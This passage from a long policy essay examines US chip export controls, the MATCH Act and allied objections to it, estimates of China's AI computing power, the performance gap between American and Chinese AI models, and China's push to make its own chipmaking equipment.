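The Dutch foreign ministry argues that each country is responsible for its own security policy and therefore for its own export controls. A spokesperson told Politico that measures that reach into other countries are "unacceptable between partners," as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The Netherlands has itself restricted some of ASML's exports to China since 2019, and IO+ reports that it prefers to judge licenses case by case.

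Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on November 25 that the government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the Dutch objection with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Sjoerdsma also raised it at a meeting of EU trade ministers that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video.

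Afterward the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU and the US both want to prevent misuse of advanced technology, but that allies should align their controls rather than have them imposed. He added that the EU and its members already had effective controls. A French minister warned that the EU would respond if the bill hurt companies such as ASML, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

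Germany has also objected. The German company Zeiss makes the optics in the Dutch company ASML's machines. The bill covers components as well as finished equipment, so a country that makes only components would also have to match the American rules.

The bill's sponsors say they want the allies to act for themselves. The Senate version describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable way to align the rules. A country that adopted matching controls would continue to issue its own licenses, and Washington would have no reason to extend US rules to that country's companies. Its government would keep the right to administer the policy, but the United States would still decide most of the content.

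Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act can both cite the licensing of two ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had required American licenses for them, and in September 2024 the Dutch government updated its own controls and took over the licensing. Amuse on X argues that this shows Washington already has enough power to bring allies along without an act of Congress. Supporters can equally argue that allies act when the alternative is American control, which is how the MATCH Act is supposed to work.

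The essay also argues that a fixed test would rule out useful bargains. Suppose Jetten offered to immediately stop servicing the best Dutch machines at several advanced Chinese plants, share intelligence about buyers, and let Washington check compliance. In return, he would want to keep judging licenses for some older factories case by case. A president might reasonably prefer that to a wider ban that took longer to work, but under the MATCH Act he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American rules.

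Supporters answer that a hard deadline gives the president more leverage because allies know he will have to act. That depends on whether allies believe the deadline will be enforced. Sjoerdsma has described enforcement as a choice for the administration, and the White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to narrow the bill to equipment for advanced chips.

### Law, time and retaliation

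Even governments that agreed with Washington might struggle to meet a 150-day deadline. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues plausibly that broad new controls would take a lot of legislative work in the Netherlands and Japan. Its claim that neither country can impose controls beyond those agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement is too strong, since the Dutch restricted high-end DUV machines in 2023 without any such agreement.

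The talks would also need experts who understand every part of the supply chain. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many experienced negotiators, cut back its contact with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. The EU could not easily negotiate for its member states, because they write and enforce their own export controls.

Japan has as much at stake as the Netherlands. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. According to CSIS, Japan and the Netherlands have taken significant steps to restrict their toolmakers, often discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public deadline in an American law would make discretion harder. The United States would also be asking for binding commitments at a time when Trump's remarks about Japan and his threats against a NATO ally have made cooperation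 with Washington less popular.

The Dutch have recently faced Chinese retaliation. In 2025 they took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly in response to American pressure over a rule on companies owned by Entity List firms. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The United States and China later settled the dispute, in which the Netherlands had borne much of the harm. Washington suspended its rule for a year, and in return Beijing restored trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants and suspended new controls on rare earths.

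Beijing has condemned the MATCH Act as "technological terrorism," TV3 reports. China could restrict critical mineral exports again, and in April 2026 it combined its existing export controls and countersanctions in one legal framework. Shared rules might make retaliation less effective in the long run, because China would find it harder to punish one supplier country and reward another. This would work only if the main suppliers acted together, and the bill would leave any country that moved early exposed to retaliation.

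Russia is the main threat to Europe, and many Europeans think the Trump administration has been too accommodating toward it, according to an analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis quoted by Freedom Bunker. That makes European governments less willing to accept economic losses for an American policy on China.

Opponents also warn about supplies of ordinary chips. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and that it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. The White House's request to spare older production would reduce this problem. But a factory can make more advanced chips on older machines by printing a layer in several passes, so a machine sold for car chips could also be used to make the advanced chips that the bill aims to stop China from producing.

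Representative Brian Mast argues that the restrictions are worth their drawbacks because losing these tools would leave China unable to produce its own chips, probably for years, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). That overstates the effect, because China already has hundreds of DUV machines and SMIC uses them to make Huawei's AI chips. ASML's Dassen argues that the restrictions would instead speed up China's development of its own tools.

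### Selling chips while banning machines

European politicians also complain of a double standard, because Washington approved H200 sales to China while pressing allies to give up equipment sales. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament.

The MATCH Act's sponsors can reply that they did not make the H200 policy, and many of them oppose it. Mast wrote the original AI Overwatch Act, and Elizabeth Warren supports all three chip bills. Eastland quotes her summary of the first two: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China." But the defense package would still let the administration approve H200s, while the Senate defense bill's version of the MATCH Act covers every immersion lithography machine.

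A government that wanted China to depend on American chips could consistently sell it chips while withholding lithography machines, so that Huawei could not produce enough chips to replace them. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make chips for many years. But under this strategy, American companies would make sales to China while allied companies gave theirs up.

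The administration's argument for selling chips could also apply to the machines that make them. If H200 sales keep Chinese developers tied to American technology, then ASML's sales should keep Chinese factories tied to Dutch technology. CSIS makes that case, arguing that the West gains influence by selling China machines that China cannot make. The administration could answer that dependence on ASML is different because Chinese factories use its machines to make the chips that would end China's dependence on Nvidia.

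## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

People who want to ban chip sales, allow them or bring allies under the same rules all rely on a view of what the controls have achieved. Supporters of strict controls expect China to hold a small share of the world's AI computing power, and its best models to fall further behind American ones as each generation takes more computing to train. China's shortage will become "more acute over time, not less," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Opponents such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect Chinese companies to find enough computing power anyway, so the gap between models should hold steady or shrink even as Washington tightens the rules. China's AI sector "has not slowed down" despite the restrictions, according to TrendForce's market research note *Domestic solutions are on track to capture nearly 90%* (2026).

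The controls could be slowing Chinese AI even if its best models keep pace, because labs might still have too few chips to test new ideas or serve many users. Most published measurements cover only the best models, so they could miss this kind of slowdown.

### China's share of computing power

Researchers usually count AI computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including from chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

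Earlier estimates gave China a larger share. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited Epoch figures of about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, and a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The drop from 15 to 10 percent may not reflect a real decline, because Epoch derived the newer figure from customs and production records. In a February note, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some of China's systems.

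*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the fullest breakdown of China's compute by source. Its count covers chips through about the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
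| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. That is 9 percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. It is close to Epoch's estimate of 10 percent, though ChinaTalk took many of its unit counts from Epoch. Including rented chips raises China's share to about 14 percent.

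The estimate for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. About 14 percent of the computing power China bought legally came from chips sold before the October 2022 rule, and the rest came afterward from chips the two companies designed to fit under the limits. So for most of the period in dispute, the controls reduced the quality of the chips China could buy but did not stop the trade.

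The smuggling and rental figures are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch puts that at roughly a third of China's computing power, excluding rented chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates rented computing at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. The upper figure is the most China could have rented, since it is roughly everything that cloud companies had available.

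ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need. It calculates that training and running them takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and, assuming that the country's whole fleet of chips is in use 20 percent of the time, again arrives at 2.8 million. The match offers limited reassurance, because assuming 40 percent would have produced 1.4 million.

Despite these uncertainties, the estimates support one part of the case for controls, that Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones and wanted more than they could get. The H200s they had ordered by December 2025 would have more than doubled the computing power inside China. Buyers sometimes over-order during a shortage, but even if many of these orders were excess, unmet demand would still be large.

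China's chips are also less concentrated, which matters for training. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The estimates do not show how much of the difference the controls caused. Chinese labs would probably have bought fewer chips than American labs even in an open market. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), though those sums leave out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms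 earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of that revenue gap is also a result of the controls, because a company without enough chips cannot serve as many paying customers.

### 100,000 H200s in Ascend chips

The H100-equivalent measures computing power but not memory, so it can mislead about what a chip is good for. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, which is higher on the H20 than on the H100, they equal about 1.8 million H100s. For running language models, China's legal purchases provided several times the capacity that the standard count suggests.

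Converting American chips into equivalent numbers of Huawei's Ascends requires the same two measurements, computing power and memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 Ascend 910Cs as 499,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.77 each, and 600,000 of the older 910Bs as 202,000, or 0.34 each. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Multiplying that TPP by 0.77 and 0.34 gives the Ascends' scores below. Their memory bandwidths are the commonly reported figures.

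| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to match 100,000 H200s on TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips needed to match on bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 100,000 | 4,800 | 100,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,100 | 130,000 | 3,200 | 150,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 5,300 | 300,000 | 1,600 | 300,000 |

A sale of 100,000 H200s would therefore have been equivalent to 130,000 to 150,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or 20 to 23 percent of the 910Cs ChinaTalk counted. These figures probably understate the H200's advantage because they use peak specifications. Nvidia's software is more mature, and ChinaTalk notes that nobody had put Huawei's hardware through the independent tests that Western data centers undergo.

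The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. By the conversion above, 3 million H200s are equivalent to 3.9 million 910Cs. The forecast remains untested because few of the H200s that BIS approved seem to have shipped.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

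Researchers measure the gap in months by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the time between the two releases. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model that led the index in that time came from the United States.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, reached a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was level with models released only two months before it.

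CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, fitted so that the difference between them predicts how often the model solves the task. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4's. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

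That is hard to reconcile with widely quoted claims that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has nearly vanished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says it "has closed almost completely." The Next Web gives Stanford's figure as 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent in October 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Bloomberg compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4.

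The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On a set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's evaluation, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could not show a large gap. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. Developers also cannot train a model on the answers to an unpublished test, even by accident. A 3-point gap on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the models compare on hard work.

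CAISI may have its own bias because it is an office of the government that imposes the controls. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

The gap has varied in 2026 without a clear trend. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That makes the lag about six months overall and four months in cyber, shorter than for V4.

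In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Despite K3's high ranking, British and American government testers found it far below the newest American models on hacking tasks, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

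By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

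The evidence does not show the steadily widening US lead that supporters of the controls predicted. Opponents also lack evidence that China has caught up, except on tests that are too easy to reveal a gap. Even if China's lag stays constant in months, the difference in ability can grow, because AI improves more in six months when progress is faster.

Chips are also only one reason for the size of the gap. Chinese developers can narrow it through distillation, training a model on answers generated by a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reports. That month, Anthropic said it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says K3's gains came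 from changes to its design. To the extent that distillation works, a lab can follow the leaders with less computing power than they needed, but it is harder to overtake them that way.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the two readings of it

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shaped the current argument over whether a shortage of chips matters. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and DeepSeek estimated its cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that worked through problems step by step, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

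Opponents of the controls concluded that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had nearly matched the best American models with few, inferior chips. DeepSeek had found ways around the slow links between H800 chips, such as reserving part of each chip to manage the traffic. It had also built its V3 model so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights took part in producing each piece of a word, which cut the arithmetic. If engineering could make up for weak chips, they argued, the controls had failed or had even pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient.

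Supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson. The H800 had the H100's full computing power for AI work, and DeepSeek could buy it legally until October 2023, so V3 showed what the first version of the rule let through. The $5.6 million also covered only the final training run, not DeepSeek's earlier research, experiments and staff. Assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the run used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, about one twenty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold in BIS's January 2025 rule. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American labs could apply them to many more chips.

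That last argument is strong but has limits. An efficiency gain that works for everyone leaves the lab with more chips ahead, but it also lets the lab with fewer chips reach a given level of ability sooner, including a dangerous one. Someone worried about a particular military use would care more about whether a lab can reach that level than about which lab is ahead.

DeepSeek's V3 is now two years old and can't settle whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek has released several models since then without overtaking the American companies, and CAISI measured its V4 as eight months behind. But the October 2023 rule has not left DeepSeek far behind.

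### What Chinese developers report

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been one. In its December 2025 paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computation than its closed competitors used. The paper is better evidence than the interview because the company was explaining a specific weakness to other engineers. It also fits the doubts that Alibaba's top AI scientist expressed in January 2026.

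The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model called R2 after failing to complete its training on Huawei's chips, and had returned to Nvidia's. DeepSeek has continued to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, which analyzes a leaked transcript of Liang's remarks on Huawei's hardware, also examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese labs can now do large training runs without American chips, though it is unclear how much longer the training took or how the model would have turned out on better hardware.

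The most specific reports came in November 2026, after BIS restricted the renting of American chips abroad. Moonshot trains on rented computing power and prefers providers outside China. If it loses all access to those providers, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that computing capacity in China could not make up for the loss, and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

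The delay in sending data over long distances matters little if a Chinese company does its whole training run on rented chips inside one foreign data center. ChinaTalk had mistakenly guessed in its estimate that this delay would probably keep Chinese companies from training large models on rented chips.

Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights. An anonymous source told Reuters that American companies' defenses against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only days, so its effects could only be predicted.

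All such testimony comes from people with an interest in the answer. A lab that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame Washington, and companies that say they are doing well on Chinese chips please a government that is promoting those chips. The reports are still useful because they describe how a shortage affects work inside a lab. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers at Chinese labs are less free to test new ideas because they lack computing power, and that this, along with much lower pay, makes it harder to attract talent from the United States. Both effects would take some time to show up in benchmark results.

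### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of the controls on Chinese AI, researchers would need to know how it would have developed without them. Economists studying the effect on trade could compare restricted products with similar unrestricted ones. No such comparison is possible for Chinese AI, because the controls cover the whole country, including all of its few leading labs.

China's lag behind the United States is not enough to show that the controls worked. Companies in Britain, France and South Korea can buy Nvidia's best chips, but none of those countries has produced a model that led Epoch's index since 2023. They are a poor guide to how China would have done without the controls, however. Chinese labs have done better than those of most countries with unrestricted access to chips, perhaps because China has more engineers and a larger home market, and they might have done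 better still without the restrictions.

Comparing China before and after the controls does not help much either. China's longest lag, 14 months, came just after the first controls, and its lag has since averaged about half that. But in 2023 Chinese labs were only beginning to build large language models in response to ChatGPT. They might have narrowed the gap under any policy, and they could have narrowed it further with better chips.

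Stockpiles make it harder to tell when the controls take effect. A chip works for years, so a model released in 2026 may have trained on hardware from several stages of the rules. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells abroad that they could not import. Any large effect should therefore appear late, as older chips fall further behind what the newest models need. Supporters of the controls make this reasonable argument, but it also lets them explain away any year in which the gap fails to widen. Their case would be stronger if they said in advance when the effect should be visible and how large it should be.

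Better algorithms can hide a shortage of chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) argues that China's practice of publishing model weights lets its labs work close to the frontier despite their limited computing power. Labs build on one another's results, and wide use of the models leads to further improvements. Benchmark scores would reflect these gains but not how much further the labs would have got with more chips.

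A chip shortage can also push developers to build more efficient models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with 750 billion weights and said that a new design let it match models of 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the lack of chips may be part of the reason, because it gave Z.ai a reason to look for savings. But nobody can count the ideas its researchers never tried for lack of chips, and those losses may be larger than the gains. The two effects would move the gap in opposite directions.

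The November 2026 rule is the closest thing to an experiment so far, because it cut off a large source of computing power all at once. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so K4 would normally appear around January 2027. If it does, either losing the rented chips hurt Moonshot less than the company feared, or it found other chips. If K4 arrives in the summer, supporters of the controls will count the delay as a success, but it could also be partly due to American companies, which were tightening their defenses against distillation in the same months. Reuters reports that those defenses had slowed Moonshot too.

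## Do the controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

The chip shortage that holds back DeepSeek and Moonshot also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy and build Chinese chips. Critics of the controls argue that Washington is gaining a few years' lead in AI but creating a Chinese chip industry that will not need American suppliers. Supporters answer that China decided to replace foreign chips and machines long before 2022, so the controls do little to increase its determination and deny it the tools it needs to succeed.

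### Beijing's position

The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back in the name of national security. After BIS issued its December 2024 rules on memory and equipment, the Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "economic coercion" and "unilateral bullying," according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024). The ministry argued that the rules also hurt American companies, because the chip industry depends on trade among many countries.

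Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made a similar charge in November 2026 about the rule on rented computing power, saying the United States "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries," according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. A Chinese academic quoted in the article called the policy "technological containment."

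Beijing also objects to "long-arm jurisdiction," its term for applying American law to business between other countries. The Dutch make much the same complaint about the MATCH Act, and People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) cites Dutch and EU officials in support. In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against such foreign laws if they harm Chinese interests.

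The Chinese government has responded to the controls by pursuing self-reliance. Its five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, published in September 2026, lists "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its measures to strengthen the industrial base, according to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026). The phrase means progress at every stage of production instead of fixes for single bottlenecks. Beijing also reportedly wants Chinese companies to make more than 70 percent of the advanced silicon wafers its chip industry uses (*China increases silicon wafer targets in global chip race*, Semafor, 2026). Wafers are the blank discs on which factories build chips.

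### Measures against American suppliers

Chinese officials have privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. Officials had also taken offense when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology. This was the administration's main argument for sales, and stating it publicly gave Beijing a reason to refuse them.

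Chinese regulators raised a different objection on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to access or control it. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the agency said Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone "a remote way to access or control them."

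The agency also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require it, is now in the defense package. Location tracking doesn't necessarily let a maker switch a chip off, but if the bill passes, Chinese officials will be able to cite an American law as well as calls for one.

CSIS reports that in December 2025, Beijing told chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, aiming for 50 percent domestic tooling by the end of the decade. Samsung and SK Hynix got one-year waivers to keep importing foreign deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines for their Chinese plants.

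China has used its control of critical minerals as leverage too. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the new chip rules. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36 percent of the world's antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China added export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced global tariffs, and widened them in October.

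Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce at a meeting in South Korea, and China suspended the December 2024 ban for a year. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, China extended the suspension to January 27, 2027. The tariff truce and the pause on the newer rare earth controls expire earlier, on January 10. Exporters still need Chinese licenses for the minerals, and China still forbids selling them to the American military.

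A week before the extension, the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented computing power (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Beijing seems to be keeping the minerals in reserve while the two governments negotiate.

### Plans before and after the controls

The main dates partly support both the view that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance and the view that China was already committed to it. Some of its plans and spending came before the controls, and some came after.

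| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | National technology plan that includes chipmaking | |
| 2014 | Plan for a world-leading chip industry | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan | |
| 2018–2019 | | Controls on the telecom firms ZTE and Huawei |
| 2021 | $1.3 billion in state support for the toolmaker Naura | |
| October 2022 | | First AI chip and equipment controls |
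| August 2023 | State companies set up the lithography firm Aishengna | |
| May 2024 | Third national chip fund, $47.5 billion | |
| December 2024 | Ban on mineral exports to the US | Controls on HBM and more equipment |
| December 2025 | Rule on buying half of equipment at home | Trump allows H200 sales |

Gregory Allen uses the early dates in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* to argue that Beijing committed to replacing foreign chipmaking equipment well before 2022. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024), he concludes that no American policy, including lifting the controls, would persuade China to stop. Consistent with that view, Beijing imposed its equipment rule in December 2025, the same month that Washington loosened its chip rules.

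Other CSIS publications disagree with Allen. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have "clearly accelerated" a long-standing localization drive while making limited progress toward their goals. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the first controls disrupted Chinese chipmaking, causing price spikes and layoffs, and then prompted an all-out effort backed by the state.

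These views are partly compatible, because a government can want self-reliance for years without its companies cooperating. A factory manager who can buy a better American machine has little reason to risk production on a Chinese one, whatever the national plan calls for. But if the American machine might become unavailable, or its maker might have to stop repairing it, buying the Chinese one becomes a form of insurance. The controls therefore gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to pursue a goal Beijing already had.

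China's push to make its own chips probably sped up before the 2022 AI chip controls. CSIS calls the 2018 and 2019 measures against ZTE and Huawei a landmark in Chinese thinking about national security, and Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) also dates the acceleration to 2019. If they are right, the 2022 controls reinforced a view Beijing already held, and selling chips again would not change it.

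Spending is harder to interpret. The newsletter AI Central reports that the fund launched in May 2024 directed investment toward SMIC and Chinese toolmakers. The fund was larger than either of its predecessors, from 2014 and 2019, but the controls may not explain the whole increase, because the AI boom had also made chips more valuable everywhere.

### The share of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China was still under a tenth in 2021, fifteen years after the 2006 plan, but rose to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates from the brokerage Bernstein cited by Hindustan Times. This rise is the best evidence that the controls sped up China's own chipmaking, although subsidies and the purchasing rule also contributed.

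CSIS argues that Chinese factories are "designing out" American toolmakers because they no longer trust them as suppliers. Allied companies gained as well, since other countries sold China much more equipment after the American restrictions. Foreign companies still hold nearly three-quarters of the Chinese market, and Chinese toolmakers are weakest in the most important machines. CSIS estimates that domestic lithography production meets about 1 percent of China's needs.

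The first Chinese immersion DUV machines went into production in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. The company absorbed teams from two older lithography companies and planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, and some critical parts of the Chinese machines still come from Japan, according to the Ukrainian business report *Конкурент ASML* from BIN.ua. Even if Aishengna meets its schedule, its 25 machines over two years would add little to the hundreds of imported DUV machines already in Chinese factories.

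Aishengna was created ten months after the first equipment controls, which fits the argument that the controls speed up China's own chipmaking. Its machines would become more valuable if the MATCH Act cut off foreign supplies. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data.

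China is much further from producing EUV tools. It had built a prototype by December 2025 but remains years from production, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Analysts cited by the *Wall Street Journal* expect China to need at least ten years to catch up with current EUV technology. Jensen Huang, however, predicted in September 2026 that China could close the chipmaking gap by 2030, a forecast that also supports his case for selling chips. ChinaTechNews' *China's Path to Advanced Chipmaking Machines by 2030, According to Nvidia CEO* (2026) casts doubt on China's readiness because there is little public evidence that its existing toolmakers can support mass production of advanced chips.

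### Huawei's protected market

Supporters of chip sales predict that Huawei will grow faster if Nvidia cannot sell in China. Huawei's output has grown quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI puts production at 800,000 in 2025 and gives a median estimate of 1.5 million for 2026. The 2025 figure matches the total Chris McGuire had used as an extreme case.

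Huawei also seems to have raised its production plans. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an earlier 2026 target of at most 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. At two dies per chip, that would have been enough for about 800,000 chips.

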